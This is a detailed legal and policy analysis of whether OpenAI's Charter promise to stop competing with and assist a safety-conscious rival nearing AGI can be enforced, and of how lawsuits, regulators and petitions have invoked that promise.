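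### A duty to follow the Charter, or only to publish it

The dispute is over how to read California's fourth paragraph. It says the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The main verb is "publish", but the words about using the principles could be either a second promise or just a description of the Charter.

There is a fair case that OpenAI promised to follow the Charter. "Will use" refers to future conduct. The numbered paragraphs come after the words "It is therefore agreed", and the attorney general recorded that he was relying on OpenAI's assurance that its representations were true. Two attorneys general also negotiated for months and counted a web page among their key concessions, which would be strange if OpenAI could ignore everything on it.

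The argument that the memorandum creates only a duty to publish the Charter rests on the stronger wording of its other provisions. Under those, the nonprofit's directors "shall" act in support of the mission, the PBC "will be contractually obligated" to supply the nonprofit with services, and the rule about safety decisions had to go into the certificate. The memorandum contains no comparable wording for the Charter. OpenAI could also cite the paragraph on entire terms, which would make it hard for California to rely on what Delaware officials told the press.

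Not For Private Gain has used both readings. In November 2025 it wrote that OpenAI had "re-committed" to stopping and assisting. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI "compliant" with the paragraph because the Charter, including the clause, was still online. Tyler Whitmer, who called the commitment binding on the 80,000 Hours podcast, signed both documents, including the passage about the missing words in the certificate. Both positions can hold if OpenAI owes the promise to the attorneys general but its directors don't owe it to the company under corporate law.

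The best reading is probably in between. OpenAI told two governments that the PBC would run itself by these principles, so it can't publish them if it has decided to disregard them. But a duty to use principles leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. It could say that it weighed the clause against the Charter's call for technical leadership and decided to keep leading. The clause is worded more firmly than a principle, but a court would still have to deal with its undefined terms and missing details.

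The Charter could also matter indirectly. The certificate contains the mission, and the Charter is OpenAI's own account of how to pursue it. If directors have to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, a lawyer could use the clause as evidence of what the mission requires when a careful rival is about to reach AGI. Not For Private Gain argues roughly this when it says the mission might require OpenAI not to compete in some circumstances. This argument seems more promising than treating the clause as a contract, but it works only if a court agrees that the decision whether to follow the clause is a safety and security issue.

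### What the April 2026 principles change

Altman's five principles of April 2026, which omit the clause, did not change OpenAI's legal obligations to California. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles, but his blog post couldn't change the memorandum, which OpenAI can't end without the attorney general's written consent. If OpenAI only has to publish the Charter, it can publish other principles alongside it.

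The newer principles matter more if OpenAI has to follow the Charter. The attorney general could then quote the June 2026 policy agenda, in which OpenAI cited those principles, as evidence that the PBC now uses a different set. OpenAI would answer with its Charter page, which in August still opened "Our Charter describes the principles we use". OpenAI can use both sets until a rival qualifies under the clause. It would then have to choose between them, because the Charter calls for OpenAI to stop competing and the newer principles do not.

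### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the strongest potential enforcers, because they are the only outsiders with both an agreement with OpenAI and a public duty to protect its mission. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both have authority over the Foundation, but Not For Private Gain points out that neither has direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit first. They would have to argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duties by tolerating the board's conduct, or that OpenAI broke the restructuring agreements.

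California's attorney general can at least ask OpenAI about the clause. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet him twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter. He could use these meetings to ask which rivals OpenAI has assessed, at no legal risk to anyone. The content of the meetings isn't public, so he may already have asked.

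Enforcing the clause in court would be harder. A judge could easily order OpenAI to restore a deleted page, and might order the directors to consider whether a rival qualified and to record their reasons. But a judge could not readily write the agreement that OpenAI and the rival had failed to reach, or order researchers to work for another company. Realistically, an attorney general could at most get the board to make a proper decision, and the board might still decide to compete.

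The attorney general could also make a much larger threat, to challenge the restructuring itself. California agreed not to object to it on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If internal documents showed that OpenAI never meant to use the Charter, the attorney general could argue that he had been misled and that his consent no longer held. A court would probably look for almost any other remedy, because unwinding the restructuring after investors have put in more than $100 billion would be so disruptive, but the threat would still give the attorney general considerable bargaining power.

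Either state may be reluctant to enforce the clause. The memorandum begins with recitals about jobs, tax revenue and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among his achievements. A suit to make OpenAI stop competing would put much of that at risk. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain, and California is investigating how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but that investigation concerns an actual incident with a victim. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger investigation by 42 attorneys general into user safety, data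 practices and child protection. A broken promise to a competitor would be an unusual addition to those subjects.

### The Foundation's directors

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public who benefit from it. This is fairly close to the Charter's line that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which has no legal effect as a statement on a website. The Foundation's directors could replace a PBC board that refused to honour the clause. As a large stockholder, the Foundation could also sue the PBC's directors, though replacing them would be quicker.

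The memorandum also requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the services and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, AI models and employees. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the Foundation could ask for a team of safety researchers and send them to help a qualifying rival, even if the PBC's board had not agreed to assist anyone.

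This would probably work only on a small scale, and it wouldn't make the PBC stop competing. The Foundation has to act reasonably, and any access to advanced research and intellectual property must preserve their value, which rules out giving a competitor OpenAI's training methods. Providing safety staff and tests would fit these limits better. The contract that sets out the details isn't public, so it might contain further restrictions.

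The Foundation's directors are unlikely to try any of this while most of them also sit on the PBC's board. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three companies favour money when it conflicts with their mission. If Lévesque is right, OpenAI's structure gives the directors the power to enforce the clause but little reason to use it.

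### Stockholders

Members of the public can't sue a PBC for neglecting its stated benefit. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over the directors' balancing duty. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The planned IPO would therefore change who can sue. At OpenAI's recent valuations, 2 per cent of the company is worth between $17 billion and $25 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation hold far more than that, but few others could, and Microsoft is unlikely to sue to make OpenAI help a competitor. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. That is less than 0.0003 per cent of the company, and a campaign group with one rich supporter could quickly buy it.

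Winning would still be difficult. Section 367 lets stockholders enforce the duty to balance, but directors who had considered the rival and kept competing could say they had balanced. Courts also give directors the protection of the safe harbour. According to Not For Private Gain in May 2025, no stockholder had enforced a PBC's mission in any reported case since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier. The investors who sued MPower's directors in 2026 complained that control had been sold too cheaply, so their case provides little precedent for enforcing a mission.

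A stockholder might have a stronger claim by alleging that directors broke the mission-only rule on safety, because that rule is in the certificate and leaves directors no competing interests to balance. The 2 per cent threshold covers suits over balancing, so it arguably wouldn't apply to such a claim. No court seems to have decided the point.

### Rivals and others who relied on the promise

A rival would benefit most directly from the clause but has no contract with OpenAI. If a promise leaves its terms to later agreements, courts usually hold that no agreement exists yet.

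Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The promise must be clear, and someone must have reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Suppose a rival delays a model by six months for extra testing because it expects OpenAI to stop competing, and OpenAI uses that time to overtake it. The rival would have suffered a loss. But OpenAI would reply that no sophisticated company would risk its lead on a promise whose key terms, "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", are undefined, and that the rival should have asked for a signed agreement first.

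The rival's best evidence would be a private assurance from OpenAI's executives, which would make the rival's reliance more reasonable. But that assurance could also defeat the claim, because it would look more like an agreement between competitors, which antitrust law might forbid, and courts don't enforce illegal bargains. Even if the rival won, a court would more likely award it compensation for lost time than order OpenAI to help.

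Employees who joined for the mission, or donors who gave to the nonprofit, could try similar arguments. Elon Musk, an early funder, has sued over OpenAI's founding promises. An employee would need to show that they took the job because of this particular clause, rather than the mission or the salary, and what they lost by relying on it.

### Deceptive statements

The FTC can act without a contract or a stockholder lawsuit. Besides enforcing antitrust law, it polices deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency has often used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, which, like the charter, are statements published on a website. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises in 2011, and Facebook later paid $5 billion for violating the resulting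 settlement.

OpenAI's Charter page is written in the present tense, so the FTC could call it deceptive if OpenAI's leaders had decided never to honour the clause but left the page up. The agency would have to show that the clause mattered to people who pay for ChatGPT, and presumably very few of them chose it because OpenAI might help a rival such as Anthropic. It would also need evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended, because failing to act on a promise whose conditions have never clearly been met is not in itself deceptive.

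The remedy is a bigger problem. In a first case, the FTC would usually get an order to stop making the false statement, and OpenAI could comply by deleting the clause. California's memorandum is an obstacle to that because it requires OpenAI to keep the Charter online. The order and the memorandum would be much more effective together than alone, because OpenAI would have little choice but to intend to follow the clause it publishes.

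*OpenAI Report Card* says that on 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The reported subjects don't include the Charter.

### Securities law after an IPO

Once OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors can sue over false or misleading statements in its offering documents without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive them. They generally do have to prove this for statements made later. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) described OpenAI as the third of three leading AI companies to start the process of going public.

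Private securities suits, though, would punish OpenAI much more readily for keeping a badly disclosed promise than for breaking one, because investors can recover money only if they lost some. Suppose OpenAI's shares trade at $100 when a rival qualifies. If OpenAI honours the clause and the price falls to $50, everyone who bought at $100 has a loss and could complain that the prospectus played down the risk. If OpenAI ignores the rival and the price stays at $100, those buyers have no loss to recover.

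The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could bring a claim if OpenAI told investors it was committed to the clause while its executives had privately abandoned it. The SEC wouldn't need to show that investors lost money. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's business dealings before the IPO, but their request concerns conflicts of interest rather than the clause. Companies escape many such claims because courts assume that no investor relies on vague statements of high purpose. A promise to stop competing is more specific than most corporate ideals, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that defence would succeed.

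### The missing mission report

Most of these routes depend on knowing what OpenAI now thinks of the clause, and OpenAI has said very little about it. In November 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to immediately publish any information about how it would implement the clause. In September 2026 the coalition was still seeking information, asking OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe the steps it has taken to prepare for using it.

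The coalition asked for this to go into the PBC's first annual report on its mission. Delaware law doesn't normally require PBCs to report to the public, so the duty comes from the restructuring agreements. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward the mission. It sets no date for the first report, but a full year had passed since the restructuring by 28 October 2026.

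OpenAI does not appear to have published the mission report. The coalition found no report in September. On 10 November, OpenAI's list of announcements, *Recent news*, had product launches from October near the top and no mission report among them. OpenAI could have put the report somewhere less prominent, and it could argue that "annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year. If there is no report, OpenAI is probably late, and the attorneys general have an easy breach to raise, because it is much simpler to prove that a report is missing than that a company is not using its principles.

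A useful report would name the people responsible for monitoring rivals, state whether they treat the question as one of safety and security, and include a draft agreement. Even one sentence reaffirming the clause would help a future enforcer, because the PBC itself would have made the statement after the April principles and while preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's lawyers may want to leave the sentence out for the same reason.

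## How lawsuits and petitions have used the clause

Nobody appears to have asked a court to make OpenAI stop competing with a rival and assist it. People have instead quoted the clause as an example of what the public would lose if investors gained control of OpenAI. Most did so between December 2024 and April 2025, when OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. Elon Musk, who brought the largest case against OpenAI, based his first lawsuit on other promises.

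### Musk's first lawsuit

On 29 February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit building AGI for humanity and would publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. Musk said OpenAI broke this agreement in 2023 by keeping GPT-4's design secret and licensing the model to Microsoft. He sued for breach of contract, among other things, and wanted OpenAI to account for his donations.

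Musk cited the Charter as evidence that OpenAI had reaffirmed the agreement. He said Altman sent him a draft in April 2018 and asked for comments. He quoted its lines on benefiting all of humanity, on concentrations of power and on OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty". He used the line on fiduciary duty to argue that the board owed nothing to shareholders. The draft differed slightly from the published Charter, saying OpenAI would act "assiduously" to minimise conflicts of interest where the final text has "diligently". Musk never quoted the stop-and-assist clause and didn't say whether the draft contained it.

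The clause would have done little to help Musk's case. He was complaining about secrecy and profit, and OpenAI could sell closed models for years and still follow the clause when a rival came close to AGI. He also can't have relied on the Charter when he made most of his donations. By his own figures, he gave OpenAI more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, about four-fifths of his $44 million total, before OpenAI wrote the Charter.

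Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI. If the court had agreed, the clause could have become useless, because no rival could have qualified for OpenAI's help after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk dropped it in June 2024, the day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the state court never ruled on what the Charter meant.

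### The federal case and Encode's question

Musk sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. This time his *Complaint* (2024) began with fraud, and he accused Altman and Brockman of tricking him into co-founding OpenAI. By November he had expanded the case to 26 claims, with his company xAI and a former OpenAI director, Shivon Zilis, as fellow plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. He explained in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that he did this partly because OpenAI was by then converting to a for-profit, which had only been a prospect in August. He asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the conversion while the case went on.

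Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, brought the clause into the dispute over the injunction. On 27 December 2024 it asked to file an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers a court information or arguments. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) included the proposed brief. Encode argued that the injunction would serve the public interest, which a judge may consider when deciding whether to grant one. It said a charity's safety commitments would weaken if a public benefit corporation took over its work.

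Encode used the clause as one of its main examples. It asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could "legally" stop competing with, and start assisting, another company in its industry. It added that OpenAI had not explained how it would keep the commitment.

Encode probably overstated the legal difficulty, since a PBC's directors may accept a loss for the sake of the mission. It had a better argument about who could enforce the promise. A PBC's directors don't owe the public the kind of duty that a charity's directors owe the people it serves. Under the plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would also have lost control of the business. OpenAI's new directors might have been free to honour the clause, but almost nobody outside the company could have challenged them if they didn't.

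OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to Encode's brief, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. On 4 March 2025 she denied the injunction because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, according to Fortune (2025). But she offered an early trial on whether the conversion was lawful, citing "the public interest at stake and potential for harm", as quoted by Courthouse News. Encode had also argued from the public interest, though the judge could easily have reached that reason without the brief.

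Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took the ruling to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). If so, OpenAI would have to use the donated assets for the purposes the donors intended. This would help the clause only indirectly, because Musk gave most of his money before the Charter. A trust based on his donations would more likely protect OpenAI's general mission than a promise it made later.

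### Whether OpenAI discouraged investors from funding rivals

Musk and xAI also asked the judge to act against what they called a "fund no competitors" edict. They alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told OpenAI's investors not to fund competitors such as xAI. They argued that this was a group boycott, in which competitors agree to cut another company off from something it needs, and that it fell under the per se rule.

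At the hearing, the judge repeatedly asked what evidence there was of a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI. She also ordered OpenAI to provide a sworn statement from Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. Altman swore that he had not told any investor in the October 2024 funding round that investing in OpenAI meant not investing in its competitors, and that, to his knowledge, nobody else at OpenAI had either.

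Altman did confirm a narrower restriction. OpenAI told investors who were to receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis that it would have to end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors. He said this prevented misuse of sensitive information and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains why the boycott claim failed. Musk could not bring the claim personally, because any injury was to xAI. xAI relied mainly on three news articles, which Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight because they were hearsay, and it had no statement from an investor. xAI's finance chief said that one OpenAI investor had refused to fund xAI because of the edict, but his statement came too late in the proceedings and was also hearsay.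 There was also no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott.

The judge also doubted that xAI had been harmed much, since it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. She accepted that OpenAI might have good business reasons to prefer investors who didn't also back its competitors. She did not decide what OpenAI had told its investors, so the original allegation remains unresolved.

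Even if everything xAI alleged were true, OpenAI would not have broken the Charter's promise to stop competing, because that duty begins only when a rival meets the clause's conditions. Until then, OpenAI can protect its secrets and seek loyal investors.

The restriction Altman described could still make the promise harder to keep. If it discourages investors from owning shares in both OpenAI and the rival, OpenAI ends up with the shareholders who have most reason to resist. Suppose honouring the clause would cut OpenAI's value by $400 billion and raise the rival's by $300 billion. An investor who owns 1 per cent of OpenAI and nothing else would lose $4 billion, while one who owns 1 per cent of each company would lose only $1 billion. The second investor would be much easier to persuade, and OpenAI might need investors' votes for a merger or their money to stay in business.

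This effect is probably small. Altman's restriction covers only investors who get confidential information and take an active part in a competitor, and some of OpenAI's investors funded xAI anyway. Honouring the clause would also require OpenAI to give a rival some of the information it now protects by cutting off investors who might pass it on.

### What former employees told the court

On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, asked to file an amicus brief. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the request for them. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

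Encode had asked whether a for-profit company could legally honour the clause. The former employees argued that if OpenAI went ahead with its plan, it "can no longer credibly commit" to stop competing and start assisting. They expected shareholders to want it to "race ahead to catch up" with a leading rival, perhaps by cutting corners on safety, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported. This seems a stronger objection than Encode's. Even if the law leaves directors entirely free to stand aside, a rival gains time for testing only if it expects OpenAI to keep its word.

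#### The Charter as a recruitment tool

The former employees also said that OpenAI's recruiters presented nonprofit control as a reason to join, especially to candidates who worried about safety. Some of these candidates reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI's work ethical. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) mentions the brief's account of a company-wide meeting in late 2020, where Altman stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight. Amodei and his colleagues were leaving at about that time, so Altman had good reason to reassure the staff who stayed.

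Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a sworn declaration, writing that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic people while "providing no real check" on its growth or its pursuit of AGI. He reached this view after a dispute over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Altman had denied knowing about the agreements, but documents he had signed later became public.

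Markov's evidence about the Charter is indirect. He concluded that Altman had lied about the agreements and inferred that Altman was probably insincere about the Charter too. That suspicion is reasonable, but the published extracts contain no record of a meeting or message in which OpenAI's leaders decided to ignore the Charter. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, which might one day benefit from the clause, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

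The recruitment evidence shows that OpenAI gained from its promises. Talented people chose its offers over its competitors', relying partly on its governance. But the former employees seem to have relied on nonprofit control and the mission as a whole. None of the reported passages describes anyone taking a job because OpenAI had promised to assist a rival.

OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that it was adopting the structure used by "other AI labs like Anthropic". The reply did not address the argument about credibility, since the former employees feared that the nonprofit would survive as a shareholder without control.

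Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief when she ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss Musk's case. She said it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so further facts are of little use. Encode had filed earlier, when she was weighing the public interest. Her refusal therefore does not show what she thought of the clause or of the twelve people's evidence.

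### The letters to the attorneys general

Less than two weeks after the former employees went to court, several of them joined Lessig and others in signing Not For Private Gain's April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune reported. The coalition used the clause more than anyone else had, quoting it twice for different purposes.

The letter cited the clause as evidence that building AGI comes second to OpenAI's mission, which is a sound reading. It also pointed out that Altman had used the same promise to defend OpenAI's structure. In a March 2023 podcast, he had said that nonprofit control allowed OpenAI to stop competing with another organisation and assist it. Two years later, OpenAI was proposing to give up that control.

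The coalition then used the clause against OpenAI's warning that American AI had to stay ahead of China's. Not For Private Gain replied that OpenAI could serve that goal by giving its computers, staff and technology to another American company or to the US government. This answers OpenAI well, but it stretches the clause, which concerns a rival's values and closeness to AGI, not its nationality. The coalition partly acknowledged this by calling it "a related scenario".

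The letter listed questions for the attorneys general to investigate, including whether the new company would recommit to the promise and whether OpenAI believed that other frontier AI companies were "not mission aligned", and if so, why. The second question is more awkward for OpenAI, because accepting that Anthropic or Google shares its mission would mean that company has met part of the test for a qualifying rival, while denying it would require reasons that outsiders can check against OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI does not seem to have answered in public.

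The coalition also asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI keep the commitment. They granted this only in part, by requiring the company to publish the Charter.

#### The petition to California and OpenAI's reply

A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 9 April. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they accused the company of failing to protect its charitable assets and of breaching the terms of its tax exemption. They wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, have the assets valued properly and distribute them to independent charities. None of these arguments depends on the clause, and the petitioners' remedy would have given the assets to organisations that had never promised to assist a rival.

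OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May 2025, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. They cited the Charter's definition of AGI, its statement of OpenAI's mission, and its line about being on the cutting edge, but did not mention the stop-and-assist clause. They mainly argued that OpenAI had to raise money to compete with much richer companies that had no charitable mission. Otherwise, they warned, AGI could end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities" who were not focused on the public interest.

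The two sides therefore drew on different parts of the same short document.

| Passage in the Charter | How OpenAI's critics used it | How OpenAI used it in its reply |
|---|---|---|
| The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, and helping others achieve this also fulfils it | Encode and Not For Private Gain quoted the part about helping others to show that OpenAI need not build AGI itself | It quoted only the part about benefiting everyone |
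| OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" | Not For Private Gain accepted this but ranked it below the mission | It presented this as part of the reason OpenAI needs more money |
| OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity | Musk and Encode cited it to argue that the nonprofit's directors must put the public first | It did not quote this, and described how PBC directors balance three interests |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a qualifying rival and assist it | Encode, the former employees and Not For Private Gain said the restructuring put this promise at risk | It did not mention this |

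Lawyers answering a petition have no duty to raise points that hurt their client, so their silence about the clause is weak evidence that OpenAI had abandoned it. Their argument about competition is more informative because they treated a rival's success as a threat to the mission, while the Charter allows for a rival whose success would fulfil it. If OpenAI believes that every company able to overtake it has the wrong purpose, no rival can be "value-aligned" and the promise will never apply.

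The lawyers named Musk's xAI, Meta and Google as examples of competitors. They left out Anthropic, the leading lab that OpenAI would find hardest to describe as indifferent to the public interest. They noted that xAI was a public benefit corporation without a charitable mission. OpenAI could say the same of Anthropic, which no charity controls, but the Charter requires only that a rival be "value-aligned", and a company can share OpenAI's aims without being a charity. A month earlier, OpenAI had itself cited Anthropic's legal form as a reassuring precedent.

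Critics have also quoted the clause selectively. Encode and Not For Private Gain both stopped before the sentence in which OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave its two-year example. Their readers could easily have thought the promise firmer and simpler than it is. Neither group needed that sentence, because they were arguing about who should control OpenAI and nobody claimed that a rival had qualified, so none of these disputes tested the parts of the clause that would be hardest to apply.

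Bonta's office also turned down Musk, refusing in April 2025 to let him sue as a "relator", a private person who brings a case in the state's name. As a relator, Musk could have claimed to be enforcing the public's rights in OpenAI's charitable assets as well as his own rights as a donor.

### The trial of 2026

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, with $150 billion at stake. OpenAI argued that no ordinary nonprofit could have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had himself supported commercial structures while he was involved. Some of the evidence concerned safeguards related to the clause, such as documents on Microsoft's power to block a merger and Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models. But the jury did not have to decide when OpenAI must assist a rival.

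In May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. A late claim fails regardless of its merits, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk.

Timing was a problem for Musk. In his first lawsuit, he recounted that after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, he asked Altman to make clear that he, Musk, had no financial interest in it. Although Musk argued that the real betrayal came later, he knew that OpenAI was no longer purely a nonprofit more than five years before he went to federal court. California generally allows three years from discovery to sue for fraud and four years to sue for breach of a written contract.

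The verdict left open whether the Charter is enforceable, because the jury did not decide whether it is a contract, whether donors or employees may rely on it, or what "value-aligned" means. The time limit that defeated Musk also might not block a suit over the clause. The period for suing over a broken promise usually starts when the promise is broken, and OpenAI can't break this one before a rival qualifies. If a rival qualified in 2028 and OpenAI refused to stop competing, the period would probably start in 2028, even though OpenAI made the promise in 2018.

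A claim that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise would be more vulnerable to a time limit, because the deception would already have happened. OpenAI could argue that anyone who read Markov's declaration in April 2025 knew enough to sue then. Under a three-year limit, that person would have until April 2028, which might be before any rival qualifies under the clause.

The verdict matters even less for the attorneys general. Musk had wanted Bonta to join him as a plaintiff, and listed him as a defendant in November 2024 only because Bonta had not responded. The finding that Musk waited too long to sue has little bearing on Bonta, whose own agreement with OpenAI dates from October 2025.

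## Why the clause has never been invoked

No public record shows OpenAI's leaders considering whether to invoke the clause, and they don't seem to have said whether it applies to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other lab. Board minutes are private, so a director may have raised the question without outsiders knowing. But Not For Private Gain has pressed the matter since April 2025, giving OpenAI several easy occasions to say it had considered the question.

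Altman cited the promise in a March 2023 podcast as an advantage of nonprofit control. His later remarks were about how near AGI was. By April 2025 he had said that OpenAI knew how to build it and that it would "probably get developed during this president's term". In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". In a New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduces, Farrow and Marantz suggested that this was arguably the moment when the Charter might call for OpenAI to stop competing. They read the clause too loosely, because a takeoff doesn't trigger it unless a qualifying rival is getting to AGI first.

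In August 2026 Altman came closer to discussing who was ahead. He told TIME that OpenAI had made mistakes and was behind where it had wanted to be in its products and pretraining research, according to a summary on 凤凰网. TIME put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. OpenAI also claimed to be 80 per cent of the way to AGI, according to ИноСМИ's Russian translation of the article, *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026). If OpenAI believes this and knows it has fallen behind its plans, it has good reason to ask whether another company is closer. But Altman was comparing OpenAI with its own plans, and doesn't appear to have said that Anthropic would reach AGI first.

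### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival just after its board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

Sutskever gave the fullest account in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, made on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday. He didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who he recalled were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. When a lawyer asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." He recalled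 that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all.

Toner disputes this. After the deposition became public, she wrote that she hadn't made the call happen and that the other directors had not supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. In testimony the jury heard in May 2026, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The two accounts of the directors' views may differ less than they appear to, since a director willing to consider the idea could easily have seemed supportive to a colleague who hated it.

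It is still unclear who made the first contact. The Information reported that November that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. He was one of at least four executives the board approached about the job. The merger idea therefore seems to have started as a way to find a chief executive, which the board urgently needed. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an automated summary of an AOL story, Toner testified that the whole executive team was threatening to resign, and Mira Murati, the interim chief, had become unwilling to stay in the post. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

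The talks were extremely brief, and Sutskever said he didn't know what Anthropic's practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests that the companies' agreements with their investors were an obstacle. This guess is plausible, since in 2019 Microsoft had obtained a veto over OpenAI's mergers. Anthropic may also have wondered what it would gain if OpenAI's staff left.

Dubach writes that Amodei declined both the merger and the job, and considers this the greatest sacrifice he could have made to show that Anthropic's commitment to safety was real. That seems generous, because Amodei would have been taking over a company whose staff were close to quitting, and according to Sutskever, Anthropic was keen at first.

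#### Whether anyone relied on the clause

No published account of the merger talks with Anthropic reports a director citing the clause, and it didn't fit the situation. OpenAI had GPT-4, probably the best model in the world at the time, and nobody is known to have argued that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The directors were trying to save a company in crisis, whereas the clause describes a working company giving way to a rival closer to AGI. The talks were more in line with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation.

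One exchange that week resembled the reasoning behind the clause. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The Charter gives her answer some support, because it allows for somebody else to fulfil the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree with her, but that his answer at the time was definitely no. Toner left the board within days, when Altman came back.

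### Five explanations

OpenAI's inaction has at least five possible explanations, and more than one could be true. They lead to different expectations about how the company would behave.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No rival has met the conditions | OpenAI checks from time to time and can explain why nobody qualifies |
| Nobody has the job of checking | OpenAI reaches no finding either way, even when a rival pulls ahead |
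| Invoking the clause would cost too much | OpenAI takes cheap safety measures, and resists expensive ones more as its value rises |
| The labs distrust one another | They cooperate on limited projects but give each other no real advantage |
| OpenAI no longer holds the view behind the promise | Its leaders stop citing the clause and propose other remedies |

#### The conditions

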